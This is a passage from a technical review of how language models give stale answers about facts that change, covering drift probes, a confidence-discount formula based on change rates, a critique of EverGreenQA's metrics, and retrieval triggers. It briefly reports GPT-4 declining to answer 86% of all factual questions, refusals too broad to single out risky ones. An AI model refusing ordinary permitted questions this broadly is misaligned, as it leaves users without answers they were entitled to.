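The closest study is *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, by Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026). They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata and tested four models without instruction tuning, ranging from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each change, they compared each model's average log-probability per token for the older and newer names. They looked for cases where the older name scored higher on a plain question but the newer name scored higher when the question began with a date. Among the changes where the model could produce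 the newer name at all, this happened in 4% of cases for the smallest model and 10% for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the date brought back the newer name in 61% to 81% of the cases of conflict.

They then trained a linear probe to detect such conflicts from the hidden state of the plain question. On subjects that the probe had not seen, its AUROC was only between 0.47 and 0.66, and Hossain and colleagues call automatic detection unsolved. These conflicts involve updates that the model has learned, whereas drifted facts changed after its cutoff, so this finding does not contradict the drift results. They also trained the probe on the layer where changing the hidden state most often changed the answer, which may not be the best layer for detection. Still, success in predicting drift may not carry over to answers that are stale for another reason.

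The same failure occurs in recent commercial models. In July 2025, Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34, which changed thousands of addresses. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found that at least 20 of 67 models tested had learned about the reform. When asked, without a date, which province an old address belongs to, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. These models had the information to give a current answer, so retraining them on newer text would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

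Models also seem to detect that facts have changed without using that information in their answers. *When Facts Change* (2026) tested models on recently updated and stable Wikidata facts. The models spontaneously reasoned about time for the updated facts and almost never for the stable ones, but this reasoning rarely affected their final answers. Smaller models mostly failed to detect a conflict, while larger ones detected it and still gave the wrong answer. This is consistent with a signal in the hidden states that has little influence on the output.

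The order in which a model learned things may be one source of such a signal. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, 2026) describes a model trained on six datasets in sequence, each about 2,600 different entities. A probe could tell entities in the first dataset from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for entities absent from the probe's own training data. If the latest holder of an office appeared early in a model's training and nothing newer appeared afterwards, a drift probe might use that. But developers usually shuffle the text for the main stage of training, so events need not appear in the order they happened.

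## Discounting confidence by how long facts last

An answer from a model's memory is right today if it was right at the training cutoff and the fact has not changed since. Uncertainty measures can help assess the first condition, and information about how often facts change can help assess the second. This is the simplest reason to expect the two to complement each other, even though uncertainty alone detected drift poorly.

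### The product formula

Let $c$ be the chance that the answer was right at the cutoff, and $S(\Delta)$ the chance that the fact has stayed the same for the $\Delta$ years since then. If the two are independent,

$$P(\text{right now}) \approx c \cdot S(\Delta).$$

The simplest choice for $S$ assumes that the fact changes at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ times per year:

$$S(\Delta) = e^{-\lambda \Delta}$$

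Suppose a model is 90% confident about a football club's head coach and 60% confident about the administrative seat of an obscure district. Coaches change about once every four years ($\lambda = 0.25$) and district seats about once a century ($\lambda = 0.01$).

| Years since cutoff | Chance that the coach is right | Chance that the seat is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
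| 2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

After two years the ranking has reversed, and the answer that the model was less sure of is the safer one. In general, a fact with the higher confidence $c_1$ and the higher rate $\lambda_1$ falls behind another fact once

$$(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,\Delta > \ln\frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

Here that takes about 20 months. If two facts have the same rate, the discount never changes their order.

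The formula ignores answers that were wrong at the cutoff but have since become right, such as when a model names a candidate who later wins the election. These should be rare. For some facts, a bigger problem is that an old answer can become correct again. If a title passes between two rivals at the same rate $\lambda$ in both directions, the chance that the original holder has it after $\Delta$ years is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + e^{-2\lambda\Delta})$. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\Delta = 2$, this is 0.68, whereas the simple formula gives 0.61.

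The independence assumption can also fail. A model's low confidence about one club's coach may be a sign that the club changes coaches unusually often, in which case a discount based on the average rate for all coaches is too small. A model may also be less confident because its training text discussed a coming change, or because the question mentions a year after its cutoff. Its confidence then already includes part of the discount, and the formula counts that part twice.

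The starting date for $\Delta$ is also uncertain. *HALLMARK (2026)*, a study of models that check citations, notes that Anthropic distinguishes a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff". A one-year error changes the coach's chance by a factor of 0.78 but barely changes the seat's (a factor of 0.99).

### Confidence as a probability

The product makes sense only if $c$ is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.90 are right. If only 60% of them were right, the chance that the answer about the coach is right after two years would be 0.36 instead of 0.55. Perplexity and entropy are not probabilities of being right, so one has to convert them into probabilities using questions with known answers. Those answers should be the ones that were correct at the cutoff. If they are current, the converted confidence already reflects some of the changes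 since the cutoff, and the discount again counts them twice.

A model's stated confidence isn't a reliable substitute. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models expressed before and after solving a problem. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before solving was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), but its confidence afterwards reached 0.79. For factual recall, the improvement was modest.

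### Predicting how long a fact lasts

Zhang and Choi (2023) introduced this approach in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, published at EMNLP. They trained BERT to predict how long a fact remains true. They turned a question and its answer into a statement, then added "lasting" and two blanks for BERT to fill with a duration. One version of the predictor distributed probability over 13 durations, from seconds to centuries, and another gave a single number.

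The training data came from TimeQA, a dataset built from 70 Wikidata relations, and from news text with explicit durations, such as a report of a goalkeeper signing a 12-month contract. In TimeQA, a fact's duration is the time from the start of one answer to the start of the next. TimeQA was much better for predicting how long facts last, while news text was better for common-sense questions about how long events take.

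The best models predicted 65% of durations in the test set to within three years, compared with 11% for a baseline that always gave the average duration. The mean error was still more than eight years, so a minority of predictions must have been very far off.

To adjust a model's confidence $c$, Zhang and Choi multiplied it by the predicted chance that the fact lasts at least as long as the time $m$ since training:

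$$c_m = c \sum_{d \geq m} P(d \mid q, a)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the model's answer and $d$ a possible duration. This is the product formula with a learned $S$. The version that predicted a single duration kept the confidence unchanged if that duration was longer than $m$, and otherwise set it to zero.

The test of the discount used 322 questions from SituatedQA, a dataset that gives answers as of 2021. The two question-answering systems had learned the answers as of 2018. T5 answered from memory, while DPR searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. By 2021, the answers to 157 of the questions had changed, and accuracy had fallen from 36.0% to 17.4% for T5 and from 37.9% to 17.1% for DPR.

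For each system, a separate classifier estimated the chance that an answer was right. To measure the expected calibration error, Zhang and Choi sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. For the AUROC, the positive cases are the answers that were right in 2021.

| Adjustment | T5: calibration error | T5: AUROC | DPR: calibration error | DPR: AUROC |
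|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.757 | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| Single predicted duration | 0.185 | 0.709 | 0.268 | 0.601 |
| Probabilities over durations | 0.131 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| Oracle that knows which answers changed | 0.116 | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.708 |

Using probabilities over durations cut the calibration error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, though the paper's introduction gives a range of 50–60%. Most of this improvement came from lowering confidence overall. Subtracting a constant from the confidence of every answer, with the same total reduction, achieved about two thirds of the improvement for T5 and nearly nine tenths for DPR.

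The discount barely changed the ranking. T5's AUROC stayed the same, and DPR's rose by 0.025, which could be chance because only about 55 of DPR's answers were right. The experiment shows that time information can make confidence better calibrated, but not that it can produce the reversals in the worked example.

The choice of questions may explain this. The reversals depend on large differences in change rates, but SituatedQA's time-dependent subset contains mainly facts that last between one and ten years. A test that mixed these with evergreen questions would have larger differences for the discount to use.

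T5's AUROC fell from 0.766 to 0.749 when the oracle set its confidence to zero on every question whose answer had changed. This could not have happened if T5 had been wrong on all of those questions, so it must have given the 2021 answer to some of them. Even perfect knowledge of which facts have changed can therefore lead to discounting correct answers.

Zhang and Choi also compared the approach with GPT-4, giving the model its cutoff and the current date, May 2023. GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, and 79% of the others. Some of that caution was reasonable, since answers that hadn't changed by 2021 could have changed later. But GPT-4 refused 86% of all questions, so its refusals were of little use for identifying the risky ones.

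T5 and DPR are very small by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the calibration experiment with a current model. Later work has mostly applied similar discounts to stored information. By default, *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running AI agents, halves the confidence assigned to each stored fact every 30 days. This applies even to facts that cannot change, so after a year the confidence that Adenauer was the first chancellor of the Federal Republic would have fallen by a factor of more than 4,000.

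In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) tested uniform decay, which discounts every kind of fact at the same rate, on an artificial database. Searches scored 0.274 without time weighting and 0.015 with uniform decay, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Learning different rates for different kinds of fact raised the score to 0.260, which recovered most of the loss but did not clearly improve on ignoring time.

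### A baseline from past changes

Elbadry and colleagues used a fact's own history to predict drift, without any information from inside the model. They counted how often the holder had changed before the cutoff and divided by the number of years observed to get a rate $\rho$. The score for a question about year $t_q$ and a model with cutoff $\tau$ is the chance of at least one change between the two dates:

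$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho (t_q - \tau)}$$

This is $1 - S(\Delta)$ from the product formula. Its average AUROC over the six models was 0.709, compared with at most 0.54 for the uncertainty measures. Within single relations, it was 0.81 for head coaches, 0.79 for heads of government and 0.72 for chairpersons, but only 0.65 for owners. The drift probe did considerably better.

Part of this success may come from the query year, which by the earlier estimate could score between 0.64 and 0.71 by itself, so the histories may have added little. The histories are also too short to estimate rates of change precisely. One change in ten years gives an estimated rate of 0.1 per year, but is compatible with true rates from about 0.003 to 0.56.

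The AUROC of 0.709 covers only the 92% of queries about facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. For the other 8%, $\rho$ is zero, so every query gets a score of zero and the AUROC is exactly 0.500. This way of estimating the rate is limited because it implies that a fact that has never changed never will.

Borrowing information from similar facts avoids the problem. If coaches in general change 0.25 times per year, one can treat this as one imaginary change in four imaginary years and add it to each club's record. With $k$ changes in $T$ years, the estimate becomes

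$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{k + 1}{T + 4}.$$

A club with no change in twelve years gets a rate of 0.06, and one with no change in two years gets 0.17. Scores can then differ between facts that have never changed, and they also rise with the query year. Elbadry and colleagues did not test this version or report a score that multiplies the hazard by the model's confidence, so their results don't show how well the full product formula would work.

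### Change rates without a dated history

Karhade applies the same borrowing at several levels. A new item starts with the rate of its setting, and a new kind of fact starts with the rate of a group with a similar description. As observations accumulate, the item's own record counts for more. The method still needs good data about some facts. Karhade's Wikipedia data come from text revisions, and the median lifetime of an article's opening sentence was 43 days. As with DynamicQA's edit counts, many of those revisions presumably changed the wording but not the fact.

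Text about the subject can also help. Shrinivasan and Razniewski trained classifiers to predict whether a Wikidata property had changed between 2017 and 2020, using balanced test sets. Given the words in the subject's Wikipedia article, the classifiers reached an F1 of 0.83 for footballers' teams, 0.73 for politicians' positions and 0.64 for clubs' head coaches. But the articles dated from the end of the period, and the classifiers gave positive weight to "2018" and "2019", so they were partly detecting reports of changes that had already happened. A model with a 2017 cutoff would not have those reports. A footballer's age, which can be known in advance, gave an F1 of 0.75.

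Another option is to ask a language model how long a fact will last. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, prompted a model for the latest plausible date at which something a user had said would still apply. That is useful for a temporary condition, but the latest plausible date overstates how long a fact typically lasts, so using it to set the expected duration would make the discount too small. Asking for the chance of a change within one, two and five years would fit the formula better.

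If a source is available for repeated checks, one can estimate the rate directly. *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) studies this problem for search engines, which can see whether a page has changed since the last visit but not how many times. If the rate is constant and a share $p$ of checks at intervals of $h$ years finds a change, then $p = 1 - e^{-\lambda h}$, and therefore

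$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(1-p)}{h}.$$

If 40% of yearly checks find a change, the rate is 0.51 changes per year, because some years contain more than one. The checks must compare the answer itself, since a page can change without affecting it.

The crudest method is to look for words in the question that suggest a changing answer, such as "today". *PACE* (2026), a system that stores answers to customers' questions for reuse, does this and by default keeps answers to those questions for an hour. The method takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it misses questions like "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain?", whose answer changes even though the question contains no such word.

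An answer may also contain several facts. *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024) found that a third of the statements it sampled contained at least two pieces of information that stay valid for different lengths of time. If the facts change independently, their rates of change add up, so an answer that names both a club's coach and its owner goes out of date faster than an answer that names only one of them.

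### Irregular and scheduled changes

With a constant rate, it makes no difference how long the current answer has already lasted. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the standard result that no other form of $S$ has this property. For all other forms, an answer that was already $a$ years old at the cutoff has a chance of surviving another $\Delta$ years of

$$\frac{S(a + \Delta)}{S(a)}.$$

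Karhade found that older values were less likely to be replaced in almost every group of data, both on Wikipedia and in simulated patient records. This can happen even if individual facts don't become more stable. Suppose half of a group's facts change once a year on average and the other half once every twenty years. The average rate is 0.53 changes per year at first, but after three years most of the facts that haven't changed belong to the slow half, and the average rate among all the unchanged facts is 0.10. This alone makes the age of an answer a useful clue when the fact's own rate is unknown.

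The exception was a group of chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give on a fixed schedule. Zhang and Choi's method is also weakest for scheduled changes, because it compares the time since training with an answer's total duration and ignores when the answer began. If a fact changes exactly every four years and the method correctly predicts that duration, it still leaves the confidence unchanged three years after the cutoff. By then, there is a 75% chance that the answer has changed, assuming the cutoff fell at a random point in the cycle.

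The start date doesn't always help, however. One error Zhang and Choi discuss is on a question about the last volcanic eruption in Iceland. In 2018 the answer was 2010, and in 2021 it was March 2021. Their model had predicted that the answer would last ten years, and they attribute the error to the missing start date. But if eruptions occur at random once every ten years on average, the chance of one within three years is 26% regardless of when the last one happened, so the prediction could have been reasonable and the answer could have changed early by chance.

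Many facts can change both on a schedule and at other times. A governor may lose an election, but may also resign or die. One can extend the formula by multiplying in the chance $r_k$ that the answer survives each scheduled event between the cutoff and now:

$$S(\Delta) = e^{-\lambda \Delta} \prod_k r_k$$

Here $\lambda$ covers only unscheduled changes. For example, Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania at Llama-2's cutoff in September 2022. If governors serve eight years on average, a constant rate of change gives him a 96% chance of still being in office in late January 2023. But his term ended that month and he could not run again, so $r_1$ is zero and the answer "Tom Wolf" was certain to be out of date by then.

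## Adding a question's predicted stability to uncertainty scores

The product formula needs a rate of change for every fact. A simpler approach is to train a classifier on two inputs, an uncertainty score and the predicted probability that the question is evergreen. Pletenev and colleagues tried this in the EverGreenQA paper. Their results are much weaker than their conclusion that the evergreen probability consistently helps, and one of their three metrics seems to be reversed.

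The test adds information about time to uncertainty scores to predict whether the model's answer is correct. The paper's appendix suggests that uncertainty could also help detect mutable questions, but the test doesn't examine this, and success at predicting correctness doesn't imply it. For example, if a model makes more mistakes on mutable questions, an evergreen label helps predict mistakes even if the model's uncertainty reveals nothing about changeability beyond what the question's wording already shows.

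### How the test worked

Pletenev and colleagues tested LLaMA 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA mostly ask for a single fact, while 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require several facts, as in "Who is the mayor presiding now where Merrill Elam was born?" They counted an answer as correct if it contained the dataset's reference answer.

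The five uncertainty measures were maximum and mean token entropy, SAR, lexical similarity and the graph-Laplacian score. For each measure, the researchers trained one classifier on the uncertainty score alone and another on the score plus the probability from EG-E5, their evergreen classifier. They also trained one on the evergreen probability alone. To build each classifier, they tuned seven types of model, from logistic regression to boosted decision trees, on 100 validation questions, then combined the predictions of the best two. They repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

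This gave eleven classifiers per dataset. The researchers compared them by AUROC, AUPRC and prediction rejection ratio, so there were 18 comparisons in all.

### Best in 16 of 18 comparisons

The researchers report that a classifier using the evergreen probability had the best result in 16 of the 18 comparisons. That count is correct, but it includes three ties. Each comparison also had six classifiers that used the evergreen probability and only five that didn't. If all eleven were equally good, one of the six would have the best result in about ten of the 18 comparisons by chance.

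On their conference poster, Pletenev and colleagues go further, saying that the evergreen probability consistently improves on the basic uncertainty measures in 16 of 18 settings. Checking this requires comparing each measure with and without that probability, which the table does for AUROC. Its last column shows the best results that Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* for the same five measures and model.

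| Dataset | Best AUROC, uncertainty only | Best AUROC, with evergreen probability | Average change over the five measures | Best AUROC in the earlier study, uncertainty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.020 | 0.63 |
| SQuAD | 0.67 | 0.70 | +0.058 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.61 | 0.63 | +0.010 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.70 | +0.006 | 0.70 |
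| MuSiQue | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.018 | 0.67 |

Across the 30 pairs, AUROC rose in 17, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 6. The average change was +0.006, but it was −0.005 on the five datasets other than SQuAD.

These changes are small compared with the sampling error. With 500 questions, the standard error of a single AUROC ranges from about 0.02 for TriviaQA to 0.04 for MuSiQue, where the model gets few answers right. Both classifiers in a pair are evaluated on the same questions, so they share some of this error, and the difference between their AUROCs may be more precise than either AUROC alone. The paper gives no error margins for the AUROCs or the differences.

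Training also seems to have added noise. On MuSiQue, the AUROC for maximum token entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.55 when the classifier also received the evergreen probability. With enough data, a classifier would learn to ignore an unhelpful input, so a drop this large suggests that training was unstable. The small validation sets may be one reason. LLaMA 3.1 8B answers about 11% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, so 100 validation questions would contain only about 11 correct answers, too few to choose reliably among seven types of model.

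The earlier study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, is consistent with this. It also used 500-question subsets of these six datasets, but computed AUROC directly from the raw uncertainty scores. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations of measure and dataset was 0.664. In the later paper, it was 0.624 for the classifiers trained on uncertainty alone and 0.629 for those that also used the evergreen probability. The earlier study's raw scores had a higher AUROC than the later two-input classifiers in 23 of the 30 combinations.

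The largest improvement in the later paper was on SQuAD, where adding the evergreen probability raised the AUROC for mean token entropy from 0.56 to 0.70. But in the earlier study, the same measure had reached 0.74 without a classifier or any information about time. The evergreen probability may therefore have recovered some of the performance lost in training. Other differences between the studies, such as the prompts or the sampled answers, could also have contributed to the difference in scores.

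### A metric that seems to run backwards

Pletenev and colleagues base their strongest claim, that the evergreen probability is "a powerful indicator" of when a model has reliable knowledge, on AUPRC. The evergreen probability alone had the highest AUPRC on four of the six datasets, but its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, about what guessing would produce. They interpret this contrast as a sign that the evergreen probability is good at identifying when a model has the knowledge to answer but poor at identifying when it lacks it.

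A simpler explanation is that the AUPRC values are wrong. Chance-level AUPRC here is the share of correct answers, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues report for their 500-question subsets. On five of the six datasets, the AUPRC of the evergreen probability is within about 0.02 of that share.

The uncertainty measures do worse than chance by this metric, although their AUROCs are well above 0.5. The next table shows this for SAR, one of the better measures. The last two columns give the AUPRC expected from SAR's AUROC if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The first of these columns is for answers ranked as intended, and the second is for the reverse ranking, with the least trustworthy answers first.

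| Dataset | Share of correct answers | AUPRC, evergreen probability alone | AUROC, SAR | AUPRC, SAR | Expected AUPRC, SAR | Expected AUPRC, SAR reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| SQuAD | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
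| HotpotQA | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| MuSiQue | 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.12 for all classifiers | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The reported values match those of the reversed ranking to within 0.02 on every dataset. The most likely cause is a sign error that treated high uncertainty as a prediction that the answer was correct. Choosing wrong answers as the positive cases wouldn't explain the values, because the chance level on SQuAD would then be 0.82, far above the 0.12 reported for SAR.

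If the ranking was reversed, better uncertainty measures will have lower AUPRCs. In that case, the evergreen probability comes first because it ranks the answers at random, while the uncertainty measures rank them in reverse.

Natural Questions is the one dataset where the evergreen probability is far above chance, with an AUPRC of 0.72. This too has a mundane explanation. Suppose the classifier gave every question the same score. There would be only one threshold to consider, at which the detector accepts every answer, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.446. Some software adds a starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and connects the two with a straight line. The area under that line is

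$$\frac{1 + 0.446}{2} = 0.723,$$

which matches the reported value. A constant score would also have an AUROC of exactly 0.50, as the paper reports for this case.

Neither the preprint nor the published version explains the low AUPRC values, which are the same in both. The code that produced the values should show whether the sign is wrong. Until someone resolves this, the six AUPRC comparisons can't count as evidence for the evergreen probability. Of the other twelve comparisons, it does better in seven, ties in three and does worse in two.

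The prediction rejection ratios are also hard to interpret, because they probably depend mostly on how lopsided each dataset is between right and wrong answers. In the ratio's usual form, a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On MuSiQue, however, the evergreen probability alone tied for the best ratio, 0.87, with an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. On every dataset, the ratio for the evergreen probability alone is within 0.04 of the share of the more common outcome, right or wrong. Adding the evergreen probability changed the best ratio on each dataset by at most 0.02. Across the 30 pairs, the ratio rose in 14, fell in 9 and stayed the same in 7.

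### Too few mutable questions

Even a perfect evergreen label could hardly have improved the predictions on these datasets, because they contain few mutable questions and the model's accuracy doesn't differ much between the two kinds. Suppose a share $m$ of the questions is mutable, and the model answers a share $a_E$ of the evergreen questions and $a_M$ of the mutable ones correctly. Let $\bar{a}$ be its overall accuracy. If one predicts that answers to evergreen questions are right and answers to mutable questions are wrong, the AUROC is half of one plus the difference between the share of evergreen questions among the right answers and among the wrong ones. This works out as

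$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m(1-m)(a_E - a_M)}{2\,\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}.$$

The table applies the formula to the shares and accuracies that Pletenev and colleagues report in another part of the paper.

| Dataset | Mutable questions | Accuracy, evergreen | Accuracy, mutable | AUROC of the evergreen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 18% | 39.9% | 34.4% | 0.52 |
| SQuAD | 12% | 17.1% | 16.8% | 0.50 |
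| TriviaQA | 6% | 66.1% | 58.1% | 0.51 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.1% | 44.8% | 34.2% | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | 10% | 36.7% | 28.2% | 0.52 |
| MuSiQue | 17% | 11.3% | 8.0% | 0.52 |

These shares are probably estimates from EG-E5, and they must come from more than 500 questions per dataset, since 0.1% of 500 is half a question. The accuracies for some datasets also differ from those in the earlier study, so the last column is approximate. It still agrees well with the AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 for the evergreen probability alone.

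The accuracies also contradict the researchers' statement that a model is likely to answer an evergreen question correctly. TriviaQA was the only dataset on which LLaMA 3.1 8B answered more than half of the evergreen questions correctly.

Such a weak input adds almost nothing to an uncertainty score. If the two are independent, then by the earlier calculation for combining EG-E5 with uncertainty, AUROC rises from 0.610 to 0.611 on Natural Questions and from 0.640 to 0.642 on MuSiQue. A test with 500 questions can't detect improvements this small.

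The gains on SQuAD, which account for the whole average improvement, are especially hard to attribute to time because the model's accuracy there is nearly the same for evergreen and mutable questions. The classifier that used EG-E5's probability alone had an AUROC of only 0.52 on SQuAD. It should have done better if the probability reflected something else useful about a question, such as its topic or difficulty.

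The classifier could also learn to weight uncertainty differently for the two kinds of question, for instance by giving less weight to a confident answer if the question is mutable. It would need enough mutable questions to learn this from. A sample of 500 MuSiQue questions would include about 85 mutable ones, and the model would answer about seven of those correctly.

Another problem is that some reference answers may be out of date. Pletenev and colleagues list questions from these datasets whose answers had changed by 2025. For example, TriviaQA's answer to "Who is fifth in line to the throne?" is Princess Beatrice, but by 2025 the correct answer was Prince Harry. The paper doesn't mention updating the reference answers for the combination test. Without an update, the test would mark Princess Beatrice correct and Prince Harry wrong. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict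 whether an answer matches an old dataset. Outdated reference answers could also explain part of the lower accuracy on mutable questions.

### What a better test would need

No later study seems to settle the matter. Elbadry and colleagues apparently did not combine entropy, past rates of change and their drift probe. Their drift and uncertainty scores are only weakly correlated, so the two are not redundant. But this doesn't show that uncertainty is useful, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with the drift score.

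Their average results suggest that uncertainty might add little to drift detection. If semantic entropy (AUROC 0.54) were independent of the other signals, adding it would raise the AUROC of the past rate of change from 0.709 to about 0.712, and that of the drift probe from 0.870 to 0.871. These estimates assume bell-shaped scores, as before, and may be too low for models that know more of the answers.

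A decisive test would have to treat the two directions as separate questions:

| What to predict | Information to start with | Information to add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the question is mutable | EG-E5's probability | Uncertainty |
| Whether the fact has drifted | Rate of change and time since the cutoff | Uncertainty |
| Whether the answer is correct today | Uncertainty | Rate of change and time since the cutoff |

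The questions should be about half mutable, with a wide range of change rates and current, dated reference answers. Researchers also need the list of past answers to separate stale answers from confabulations. With an even split, the evergreen label can add much more to an uncertainty score. If a model answered 60% of the evergreen questions and 30% of the mutable ones correctly, the label alone would have an AUROC of 0.65. Combining it with an independent uncertainty score that also reaches 0.65 would raise the AUROC to about 0.71.

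Mutable and evergreen questions should also be similar in other ways, especially in the type of answer and how well known the subject is. Otherwise, the evergreen probability could help merely by identifying hard questions. Since exact matching is difficult, researchers could include these properties as inputs in both versions of the classifier and measure how much adding the evergreen probability improves it.

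Experiments should put the same questions to several models with different training cutoffs. EG-E5 gives a question the same probability whether a model's data ended last month or three years ago, although the risk of a stale answer is much higher in the second case. If information about time helps predict correctness, it should help more for models with earlier cutoffs.

A plain logistic regression would be better than an ensemble chosen on 100 questions. For the third comparison, the product formula suggests using the logarithms of the calibrated confidence and of the chance that the fact has stayed the same, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The researchers should train on some datasets and test on others, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that classifiers of this kind transfer poorly, with accuracy dropping by almost half in the worst cases.

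There should also be a placebo test that shuffles the evergreen probabilities among the questions, so that the classifier receives a second input with the same range of values but no information. If the shuffled probabilities change the AUROC as much as the real ones do, the changes come from the training procedure. This test would be easy to run on the six existing datasets and might explain the results on SQuAD.

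Finally, the test needs enough questions. Suppose the AUROC is about 0.70, right and wrong answers are equally common, and a gain of 0.02 would be worth having. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the 5% significance level, the test needs about 2,100 questions if the errors of the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, and about 5,300 if the correlation is 0.5. EverGreenQA would be large enough at the higher correlation, but EG-E5 was trained on most of its questions, so researchers would have to retrain EG-E5 in folds and score each question with a version not trained on that question. They would also need to update the answers to the mutable questions.

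## Deciding when to look an answer up

A system that can search the web can replace a stale answer with a current one. But each search takes time and money, and the results can mislead the model, so the system has to choose which questions to check. A staleness signal can help even if it is often wrong about individual answers, as long as it tends to rank stale answers near the top.

Searching can also help with questions whose answers never change. Pletenev and colleagues gave LLaMA 3.1 8B reference passages for the questions in their six datasets. On Natural Questions, this raised accuracy by 26 percentage points for evergreen questions and 29 for mutable ones. Mutable questions gained more on MuSiQue (23.5 points against 16.5) and slightly less on SQuAD. A small model lacks many facts that never change, so a system that searched only for mutable questions would lose much of the benefit.

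### Triggers based on uncertainty

Many methods search when the model is uncertain. FLARE has the model draft its next sentence and searches if any token in the draft falls below a probability threshold. It builds the search query from the draft, and the model then rewrites the sentence using the results.

DRAGIN scores each token by its entropy multiplied by how strongly later tokens attend to it, and ignores words such as "the". Uncertainty about a surname that the rest of the answer depends on can therefore trigger a search, while uncertainty about wording usually won't. SeaKR samples several answers and searches if the model's hidden states at the end of each vary widely.

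These methods suit questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. If a model names a former governor as the current one with full confidence, none of them will trigger a search.

### What made GPT-4o search

In May 2025, Pletenev and colleagues asked GPT-4o a balanced set of 400 EverGreenQA questions through its web interface and recorded when it searched. Its decisions to search correlated at 0.77 with the linguists' evergreen labels and at 0.66 with the predictions of the team's classifier, EG-E5. Correlations with the eleven open models' uncertainty ranged from 0.20 to 0.36.

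If GPT-4o searched on about half of the questions, a correlation of 0.77 means its decision matched the linguists' label almost nine times in ten. Mutability was the strongest predictor of its searches among the signals compared.

However, they did not measure GPT-4o's own uncertainty. An open model may have high uncertainty about a fact when GPT-4o has low uncertainty, so the low correlations don't show that GPT-4o's searches were unrelated to its own uncertainty. It is also unclear what mechanism produced the high correlation with the labels. OpenAI could have trained the model to search on changing topics, written a rule into its instructions or used a separate classifier. Words such as "current" might also have been enough to trigger a search.

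There is weak evidence that GPT-4o's searches depended on something besides mutability. The open models' uncertainty correlated with the labels at about 0.28 on average. If GPT-4o had responded only to mutability, their uncertainty should have correlated with its searches at about 0.77 × 0.28 = 0.22. The actual average was 0.30, and the correlation was higher than expected for all eleven models. Perhaps GPT-4o also searched more often for obscure subjects. But all eleven correlations come from the same 400 questions, so the excess could be due to chance.

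Outsiders often can't run the missing test, because many closed models do not expose their token probabilities, let alone their hidden states. They can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, but ten answers may well cost more than one search. A classifier that takes only the question as input needs neither access to the model's internals nor repeated answers.

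### Checking one question in five

Elbadry and colleagues compared triggers by allowing each the same number of lookups. In their first simulation, they ranked each model's test queries by a trigger's score and replaced the answers to the top 20% with the correct ones from Wikidata. The table shows the share of stale facts that each trigger caught. For four of the triggers, it also gives separate figures for facts that had changed at least once before the model's cutoff and facts that had not.

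| Trigger | All facts | Changed before the cutoff | No change before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% | – | – |
| Correctness probe | 29% | – | – |
| First-token entropy | 45% | 45% | 44% |
| Volatility (past rate of change) | 49% | 52% | 20% |
| Drift probe | 63% | 64% | 48% |

The correctness probe is the same kind of classifier as the drift probe but is trained on whether answers were correct, so the drift probe's better performance comes from its training labels. On facts with no earlier change, entropy did nearly as well as the drift probe, and volatility did no better than chance. Those facts make up only 8% of the queries, too few to draw a firm conclusion from a four-point difference.

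The drift probe's lead in overall accuracy was smaller. Checking 20% of the queries gave an accuracy of 71.7% with random choice, 73.0% with entropy and 76.5% with the drift probe. The random result implies an accuracy of about 65% before any checks, since

$$0.646 + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.646) \approx 0.717.$$

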